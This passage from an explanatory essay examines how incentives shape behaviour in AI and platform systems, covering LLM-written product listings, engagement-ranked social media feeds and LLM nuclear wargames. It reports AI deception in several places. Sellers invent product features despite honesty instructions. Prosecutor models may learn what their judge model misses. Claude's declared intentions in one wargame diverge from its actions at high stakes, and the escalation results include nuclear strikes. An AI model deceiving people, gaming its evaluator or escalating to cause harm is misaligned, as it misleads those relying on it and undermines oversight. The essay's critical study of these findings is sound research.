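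The penalty counts only the kinds of tactic used, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without increasing the penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and judged the final results, so the prosecutors may partly have learned what that model fails to detect.

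A marketplace has a harder problem, because it usually can't check whether a seller's claims are true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated one in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure they invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. Yang and colleagues left the models as they were and changed the rules, so that complaints lowered a seller's reputation and a lower reputation reduced its sales. The penalty was

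*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the rate of complaints, *r* the seller's reputation between 0 and 1, and *c* the overall severity. Since satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, the platform ignores complaints up to a threshold τ, about 7.5% in their simulation. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none. The extra severity compensates for buyers checking a trusted seller's claims less carefully.

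Sellers made up far fewer features once doing so lost them sales, and kept making them up when it didn't hurt their reputation. But the models didn't reliably connect the invented features to the lost sales on their own. The change depended on a short note, sent after a seller's reputation had fallen, suggesting that it reconsider its behaviour. Explaining the reputation rule in advance didn't prompt the same reasoning. A platform that relies on sellers' self-interest may therefore also have to tell their software what serves that interest.

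## Social media feeds ranked for engagement or for other goals

People who post on social media learn from their readers' reactions, much as El and Zou's models learned from simulated reactions. But a ranking algorithm first determines how many readers see each post. The platform's owner chooses what the algorithm maximises, usually engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.

Billions of people use these feeds, and researchers have randomly assigned thousands of them to different rankings. The evidence on the effects of the ranking objective is therefore better than for pricing or bargaining.

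### From predictions to a feed

When someone opens the app, the platform gathers posts it could show and predicts how likely this person is to react to each one in various ways. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction, such as a like, and *w* is its weight. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

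Suppose the platform is ranking three posts for one user and makes these predictions. The last column is the probability that she would say she wants to see such posts, minus the probability that she would say she doesn't.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Wants to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Local news report | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
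| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.3 |

If likes, comments and shares all have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.34, the news report 0.26 and the angry post 0.21. If the company then decides that comments and shares are signs of real interest and raises their weights to 10, the angry post scores 1.65, the news report 0.80 and the photo 0.70. The order reverses even though the algorithm's predictions are the same and nobody programmed it to favour anger.

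The company could also count what the user says she wants. If that column gets a weight of 5, the photo's score rises to 3.20, the news report's to 2.80 and the angry post's to only 0.15.

This algorithm optimises, but not very strategically, because it predicts how readers will react to existing posts without accounting for how authors will change their posts once they see what does well.

### How authors adapt

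Suppose two political parties compete for 100 units of attention, and each can post either measured arguments or angry ones. If both post in the same style, they get 50 each. If only one is angry, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. An angry party then loses 10 units because it puts off some of its supporters. Each party therefore does better by being angry, whatever the other does. It ends up with 60 instead of 50 if its rival is measured, and 40 instead of 30 if its rival is angry. Both parties choose anger and end up with 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had stayed measured.

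If different ranking weights let a lone angry party take only 55, it nets 45, which is less than it would have earned by staying measured. Staying measured against an angry rival also earns 45, while joining in earns 40. The platform can therefore create or remove this prisoner's dilemma by changing the weights, even if neither party uses AI.

Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. In January 2018 the company changed its feed to promote "meaningful social interactions" by showing more posts from friends, family and groups. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which reviewed internal memos, reported that the new algorithm gave heavy weight to reshared material. Facebook's researchers concluded that this weighting amplified angry voices, and found that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares.

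Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because outrage produced comments and reactions. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

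The effects may have extended beyond posts to party policy. The Wall Street Journal reported that some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Stars and Stripes (2021) describes a Facebook document from April 2019 in which Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online.

Facebook replied that research on wellbeing had motivated the change, because people benefit from meaningful engagement with friends and family, and that it had since refined the ranking. It also said that everyone has a "rogue uncle" with strong views, whose posts people were now more likely to see. The intention may well have been good, but an algorithm can't observe whether a conversation is meaningful, and bitter arguments also produce many comments.

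The documents are some of the best evidence for the broader claim about institutions, because they describe political parties competing differently after Facebook changed its ranking. But they are mostly complaints, and a party that has run a nasty campaign has good reason to blame Facebook for it. Complaints also can't show how the party would have campaigned under the old ranking. The conclusions of Facebook's own staff are more persuasive, since the company had little to gain from them.

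### What users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favours angry tweets, or whether users see them because they follow angry people. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

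The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
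| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's engagement algorithm showed users angrier tweets than the accounts they followed can explain. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter had found in internal experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent is a poor guide to which political tweets people want.

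Ranking feeds by what people say they want also has problems. In the study, re-sorting each person's 20 or so tweets by stated preference reduced anger and hostility, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking the less hostile tweet first when two were equally preferred greatly reduced this problem, although a platform can choose from far more than 20 tweets.

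The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence. If users have learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm ranks such tweets higher, they appear in the chronological feed too.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw on X (formerly Twitter) to look for effects on affective polarisation that would still be present a week later, not just immediately after reading a post. Affective polarisation is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party, as opposed to disagreement about policy.

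The experiment did not need X's help, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model then checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with three days of ordinary use before the ranking changed, and 1,256 people completed it.

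One experiment moved hostile posts far down participants' feeds, cutting exposure to them by 91%. A parallel experiment added more hostile posts. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs did. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly.

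The symmetry makes the result more convincing, although both estimates are uncertain and the true effects could be close to zero. Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

In the study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement algorithm could therefore make feeds more hostile without favouring hostile posts, by showing more political posts, about a third of which were hostile in these feeds.

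The final version of the paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025 and reports an effect of about two points in each direction.

### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Removing hostility is one alternative to ranking for engagement. Another is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, although it selects notes rather than ranking the feed. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful.

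Suppose 16 of a note's raters lean left and 4 lean right. Note A wins over all 16 on the left and nobody on the right, so 80% of its raters approve. Note B wins over 12 on the left and 3 on the right, or 75%. A simple vote would favour A, which only one side likes. The algorithm instead models each rating roughly as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

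The algorithm has no data on which party a rater supports, so it estimates viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. This simplified example leaves out the average rating and the raters' generosity, and sets viewpoint at −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Note A has an estimated helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of −0.5, which gives a rating of 1 from the left and 0 from the right. Note B has an estimated helpfulness of 0.75 and a viewpoint of 0, which gives 0.75 from both sides. X shows notes whose estimated helpfulness is high enough, so Note B is more likely to appear.

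This makes it harder for a majority to win by sheer numbers, but the misleading post keeps spreading while ratings from both sides come in. If one side refuses to accept an accurate correction, the note may never appear, so the system can fail on the most divisive subjects. Both sides can also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a note is accurate. Finally, a group of raters could act strategically by building up a record of voting like its opponents, then using that record to make a partisan note look as if it had support from both sides.

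Bridging algorithms at X and at Polis, a tool for online consultations, have had "varying success", according to Saltz, Jalan and Acosta in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

### Six months with a different feed

The largest test of alternative rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed algorithms and a panel of experts judged them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two of their own algorithms in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A "prosocial" ranking here gives weight to how users treat and regard people outside their own group.

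The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person was randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' normal ranking.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
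| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

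Together, the five algorithms reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD, a tiny change that would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they became cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals two and a half years of polarisation. The comparison is correct, but the reduction equals that many years mostly because the national average moves so slowly.

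The result is also less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Polarisation passed only the usual 5% threshold, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the algorithms had any effect, ten independent tests at that threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. But all five estimates pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect with a different method, so a small real effect seems more likely than none.

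Users also became slightly more trusting of other people in general, but the researchers found no effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, wellbeing or knowledge of the news. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising, since one algorithm's only change was to add news.

The effect of Diverse Approval, the algorithm closest to bridging in the strict sense, on polarisation was not statistically significant. Moving constructive posts up didn't clearly reduce polarisation by itself either, although also downranking toxic posts didn't make a statistically distinguishable difference. The experiment therefore supports changing the objective in general more than bridging in particular.

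*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) suggests one way to strengthen Add News. In a simulation with 13,835 language model agents, moving verified news to prominent positions increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or attaching a celebrity's name did. The researchers checked only the effect of adding news against a study of real people, and the results broadly agreed. The simulation measured engagement with news, and increasing that does not necessarily reduce polarisation.

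Six months of treatment had no larger an effect than Piccardi's single week. The algorithms, participants and measures all differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that the benefits accumulate. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because people would then adapt what they post and the change would also reach phones, where most scrolling happens. This is plausible, since Facebook's 2018 change suggests that people who post respond when a whole platform changes its ranking weights, and an experiment on a few thousand scattered readers gives them no reason to.

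### When switching the algorithm off changes little

In other field experiments, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

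Stray and colleagues report that further experiments with Meta, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also had no effect on polarisation. The reshare result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Facebook's memos, because if the worst material spreads through reshares, removing them should have helped. Perhaps the harm came mainly from what publishers and parties chose to write, which would have been the same for every user in the experiment.

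Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off is a poor way to test the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching from it to the ranked one.

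Switching to the ranked feed moved users' political opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching away from the ranked feed had no comparable effect.

The accounts people followed seem to explain this. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed a conservative account, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed. People who start following an account while using the ranked feed tend to keep following it after they switch to the chronological feed, so they continue to see its posts.

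This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing lock-in. Removing the algorithm did not restore the earlier state, because few people bother to unfollow anyone. But the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and users who had avoided the default feed may be unusual in ways that made them react more strongly. This kind of lock-in is also much easier to leave than an arms race, since users can undo it with a few clicks.

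X's algorithm changed what people thought about policy and the news, but affective polarisation, meaning hostility to the other party, didn't measurably change in either direction. This experiment therefore offers little support for the idea that engagement ranking makes politics more adversarial. Milli and colleagues found more hostility just after people read individual tweets, but such reactions may fade, as the emotions in Piccardi's experiment did.

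### Would a feed without ranking be better?

Perhaps people would produce similar problems without an algorithm. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this by building a small social network of 500 language model agents, each with a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, during which the agents could write posts about the news, repost each other and choose whom to follow.

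They soon divided by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index,

(ties across parties − ties within a party) / all ties,

which runs from −1 for complete separation to +1. It averaged −0.84, which means that about 92% of the ties were within a party. The top tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers than moderate ones.

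Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without engagement optimisation. Their basic network doesn't quite show that, because half of each agent's timeline came from accounts it didn't follow, and the simulation favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. In another version, they replaced those posts with a chronological selection, which is a fairer test.

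In that version, attention was spread far more evenly. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, compared with 203 before. But the parties stayed just as separate, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. So the counter-argument holds for separation and for the advantage of partisan users, but much less for the concentration of attention.

Partisan users had a small advantage to begin with. The correlation between partisanship and follower numbers was 0.11, so partisanship explained only about 1% of the differences in popularity. The agents may also have been reproducing descriptions of Americans on social media from their training text. The researchers got similar patterns with two other language models, but those models learned from much the same kind of text.

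Bridging increased ties between the parties the most, but only to about 13% of all ties (an E–I index of −0.74). It also weakened the link between partisanship and popularity, but attention became slightly more concentrated because few posts scored well on empathy and reasoning. Showing agents more posts from the other party had almost no effect, because they still engaged mostly with posts from their own party.

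These results give reason to doubt that a chronological feed would fix political argument online. They are weaker evidence about whether ranking makes it worse on a real platform, where the agents would be people with jobs and families, some of whom would log off.

### What the platform gives up

Ranking for something other than engagement usually reduces engagement, as expected, though the losses can be small. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the five algorithms reduced active time by an average of 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. X's own ranking may therefore have fallen short even at holding people's attention, at least on desktop computers.

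Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent or likes in the 2024 version of their paper. According to ScienceBlog's account of the *Science* version, however, participants who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw.

Users of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's algorithms also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, possibly because both showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. The algorithm that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation by about as much as Add News, without a significant loss of user satisfaction. It therefore looks like the better option for a platform that wants to keep its users happy.

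Even a small loss may matter to a company that expects its rivals to change nothing. Each participant in the challenge had all three feeds altered at once, so someone bored by the altered Facebook feed couldn't switch to an unaltered X feed in the same browser. The 22 seconds are therefore an estimate of what Facebook would lose if X and Reddit changed too, and it might lose more by changing alone. At Facebook, the fear of losing engagement counted against proposed fixes to the 2018 ranking, according to Newser's account of the Journal's reporting.

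The researchers ran all five algorithms from outside the platforms, and they don't report that Facebook, Reddit or X kept any of them. Companies have made some narrower changes. X uses bridging to choose notes, and YouTube has long used viewer surveys as one signal among many, according to Saltz and colleagues. A survey signal lets a company give some weight to what people say they want while still ranking mainly by engagement.

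## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't stage a real nuclear crisis, so the evidence on how AI would behave in one comes from wargames, in which players act for states or armies and organisers work out the results of their moves. In the best-known game played entirely by AI, nearly every crisis turned nuclear. This result gives only limited support to the claim that strategic AI competes harder than people do, because the rules rewarded escalation and nobody has played the same game with people.

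### Two states and thirty actions

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a series of crises. He based the states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, giving one the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

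In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly declared what it intended to do and then privately chose its action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions, an idea Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw a description of each action but not its number.

| Number | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
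| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military actions |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear warnings, such as a test explosion |
| 450 to 725 | Three kinds of limited nuclear attack |
| 850 and 950 | Two threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The opponent saw only the result and couldn't tell that it was an accident.

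Under Payne's procedure, each side saw the other's public declaration only after both had acted, although he describes the declarations as a way for the two sides to communicate within a turn. A model could build a reputation with its declarations, but it couldn't use one to prevent an attack it expected that turn.

### What the models did

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne saying the agents are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

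| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 (limited nuclear attack) or higher | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 (threat of all-out attack) or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1000 (all-out attack) | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Payne counts everything from 450 upwards as "tactical use", meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield, even though 850 and 950 are threats. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening the enemy's cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon, so the 95% figure that most reports quote may be slightly too high.

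All-out attacks were much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached 1000 twice, both times because an accident raised its choice, from 950 in one game and from 725 in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the enemy was about to strike first.

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After any nuclear action, including a warning, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. Axios applies this figure to cases where the enemy had used nuclear weapons. But for actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (four of 28 cases) in another.

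None of the models ever chose any of the eight options below zero, which were concessions, even when they were losing badly. Their most accommodating choice was to send their forces back to where they started, which they did in 6.9% of their choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

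Payne also describes Claude as cunningly deceptive. Claude's mildest actions matched its declarations 84% of the time, but it went further than declared in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 and in 60% of those above 500. He concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Some of Claude's written reasoning fits this, such as its statement that a sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation" by an opponent who expected restraint.

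Part of the pattern, however, comes from sorting the turns by how severe the action was. A declaration can hardly be more severe than a very severe action, or milder than a very mild one. A model that departed from its declarations at random would therefore also seem honest or timid when its actions were very mild and treacherous when they were very severe.

### How a deadline reversed the ranking

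In the nine games with no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents learned that they could take territory from it with little risk. It made many threats (241 over the whole tournament, about seven times as many as Claude) but rarely backed them up. It lost to Claude three times and to Gemini once.

The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, unless one side had already won outright, which happened well before the deadline in half of these games. GPT-5.2 now reached 450 or higher in every game and beat Claude in all three of their meetings. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. In one game, over a deposit of rare minerals, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

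Game theory predicts something like this. The two shops could keep their prices high because a seller that undercut the other would lose profits in later weeks. If both know which week is their last, undercutting in that week can't be punished later, so both price low. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the week before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first week. GPT-5.2 didn't reason that far back, since it often stayed restrained until close to the deadline, but it did act differently in the last turns.

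The wording of the deadline seems to have mattered as well as its existence. GPT-5.2 knew about the 40-turn limit and reached it twice, but it never went above 450 in games without a shorter deadline.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. In two of the four deadline scenarios, losing meant the destruction of the model's country or government, which is a good reason to take risks even without a deadline. The mineral game is better evidence of the deadline's effect because its stakes were economic. Payne also mentions early rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive. Those rounds would be close to a fair comparison, but he doesn't report figures for them.

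### A game that rewards escalation

Payne's rules awarded territory each turn to the side that took the more severe action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions' severity scores. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Suppose two states are fighting a full conventional war (80) and each is considering a limited nuclear strike (450).

| | B fights conventionally | B uses a nuclear weapon |
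|---|---|---|
| **A fights conventionally** | No change in territory | B gains territory |
| **A uses a nuclear weapon** | A gains territory | No change in territory, and each side loses about 23% of its conventional forces |

A player that cares mainly about territory does better by using the nuclear weapon, whatever the other side does. If both sides use one, neither gains ground and both lose much of their army. The game is therefore close to a prisoner's dilemma, and a strategic optimiser that aims for territory should escalate. The models didn't have the numbers behind these outcomes, but they had access to the change in territory after each turn.

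The same rule may explain why no model made concessions. Any action below zero widened the gap in the opponent's favour, and nothing in the rules rewarded a settlement. One unused option was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire, but the other side had no way to accept it and end the crisis on agreed terms. Every game had a winner, because when neither side had won outright by the time limit, Payne awarded victory to whichever was ahead.

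This scoring gives no credit for avoiding war, as GPT-5.2's game against itself shows. For 40 turns, two nuclear powers in a tense dispute did nothing worse than announce that they were considering nuclear weapons. The final balance was −0.48, less than a tenth of what was needed to win outright. Payne calls this a stalemate produced by "mutual passivity", though most people would call it a success in a real crisis.

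The instructions reinforced the incentives in the scoring. They told models in the alliance crisis that backing down would make partners defect, and models in the first-strike crisis that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". One scenario mentioned the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons, but added that all options had to be considered. Claude once justified a threat against cities by citing its role as the aggressor and a statement in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

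Something similar applies to Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman" because it described its unpredictability as a tool. That idea was already in the profile of one of the two leaders, which said that his unpredictable behaviour kept adversaries guessing. Claude also wrote about using unpredictability when it played that leader, but Gemini did so about twice as often, so the models do seem to differ.

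### Payne's answer and his critics

Payne anticipated the objection that he had primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He replies that a recognisable setting lets them draw on relevant knowledge, and that each model kept its own style whichever state it led. He also points out that the same instructions produced very different behaviour, from GPT-5.2's restraint to Claude's steady escalation. If the setting had determined the results, the models should have acted alike. (He reports similar differences between the companies' models in his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Baptiste Alloui-Cros.)

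This is a good argument that the models differ from one another, but a weaker defence of the overall level of escalation, because rules that made every model escalate more by a similar amount wouldn't change the differences between them. Somebody would have to rerun the simulations with different rules to find out how much the rules contributed.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a small-scale simulation by League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received additional battlefield nuclear weapons, and the crisis ended without a demonstration.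 In the third, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon used.

More weapons didn't cause a nuclear war, but an explicit objective apparently did. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit that they can't tell whether the objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model and scenario, varying the objective and the choice of moves separately. That would be a cheap way to settle much of the argument.

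*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to their training data instead. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to end a war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private conversations, which language models don't learn from.

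This is plausible, and it resembles the worry that economics students learn to defect. But Panda and Reddie offer no experiment to support it, and GPT-5.2 presumably learned from much the same books as the other models. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was more restrained because its later training on human ratings rewarded answers that people considered harmless. He thinks this training raised the model's threshold for escalation but didn't rule escalation out, and that a deadline was enough to make it escalate. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training methods.

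### Would people have done better?

Payne compares his models with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. But no leader since then has been in a contest like his game, in which players had to win the most territory in 15 turns. League and Dawson note that human players in wargames are also strongly inclined towards action, because they take part in order to act. Military officers given the same goal might well have used nuclear weapons too.

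The main comparison with people dates from 2024, when Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and add that the game had no nuclear options. The study therefore provides some support for the claim that AI escalates more than people do, but not for the claim that it is more willing to use nuclear weapons.

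Another study from 2024, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, had five language models run invented nations without human oversight. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI's summary describes their behaviour as hard to predict. The study is mainly of historical interest because it had no human players and its models are now several generations old, but it did establish that escalation wasn't unique to Payne's design.

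### Asking for a recommendation instead

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in short scenarios written by experts. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Each scenario ended after the model answered once, so the model had no opponent to beat or score to improve. The researchers asked every model each question five times, with the options in random order.

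The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

Some of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a rate per decision and the second is the share of games in which either side used nuclear weapons at least once. An average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). A low rate per decision therefore wouldn't be very reassuring in a long crisis, although the difference in counting can't account for all of Payne's result.

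GPT-5.2 allows a more direct comparison because it was also tested in a third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which examined the language of the instructions. The model advised the only nuclear power in a two-sided contest for a resource. It was the final round, launching guaranteed victory, the enemy couldn't retaliate, and the model was told that the leadership expected to win.

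GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 English-language runs. In Payne's games, it reached 450 or higher in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. In Jensen and colleagues' crises, it recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of its answers. The researchers used somewhat different settings, and Touchent limited how much the model could reason. Even so, a fixed disposition towards nuclear war can't explain such a range, and what the game rewarded seems to matter a great deal.

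Launch rates also depend on the model. In English-language runs of Touchent's contest with the two sides level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, launched in 93% of them.

### What reduced escalation

The table shows some of the larger reductions from the two 2026 studies and two cases in which a change of language had little effect.

| Change | What the percentage counts | Before | After |
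|---|---|---|---|
| Advising the United States instead of North Korea (average of eight models) | Nuclear threats and use | 31% | 10% |
| ERNIE instead of GLM | Nuclear threats and use | 23% | 8% |
| Opus instead of Sonnet, sides level | Launches | 93% | 0% |
| Japanese instead of English: Sonnet, sides level | Launches | 93% | 17% |
| Japanese instead of English: Sonnet, far ahead | Launches | 40% | 0% |
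| Japanese instead of English: Sonnet, far behind | Launches | 97% | 90% |
| Japanese instead of English: Opus, far behind | Launches | 90% | 43% |
| Japanese instead of English: Gemini Pro 3.1, far ahead | Launches | 53% | 13% |
| Japanese instead of English: GPT-5.2, far ahead | Launches | 100% | 97% |

Changing only the country that a model advised had a large effect. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser might take that into account.

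Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the share of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for both GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. Leaving such sentences out of a briefing is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it won't make an aggressive model cautious.

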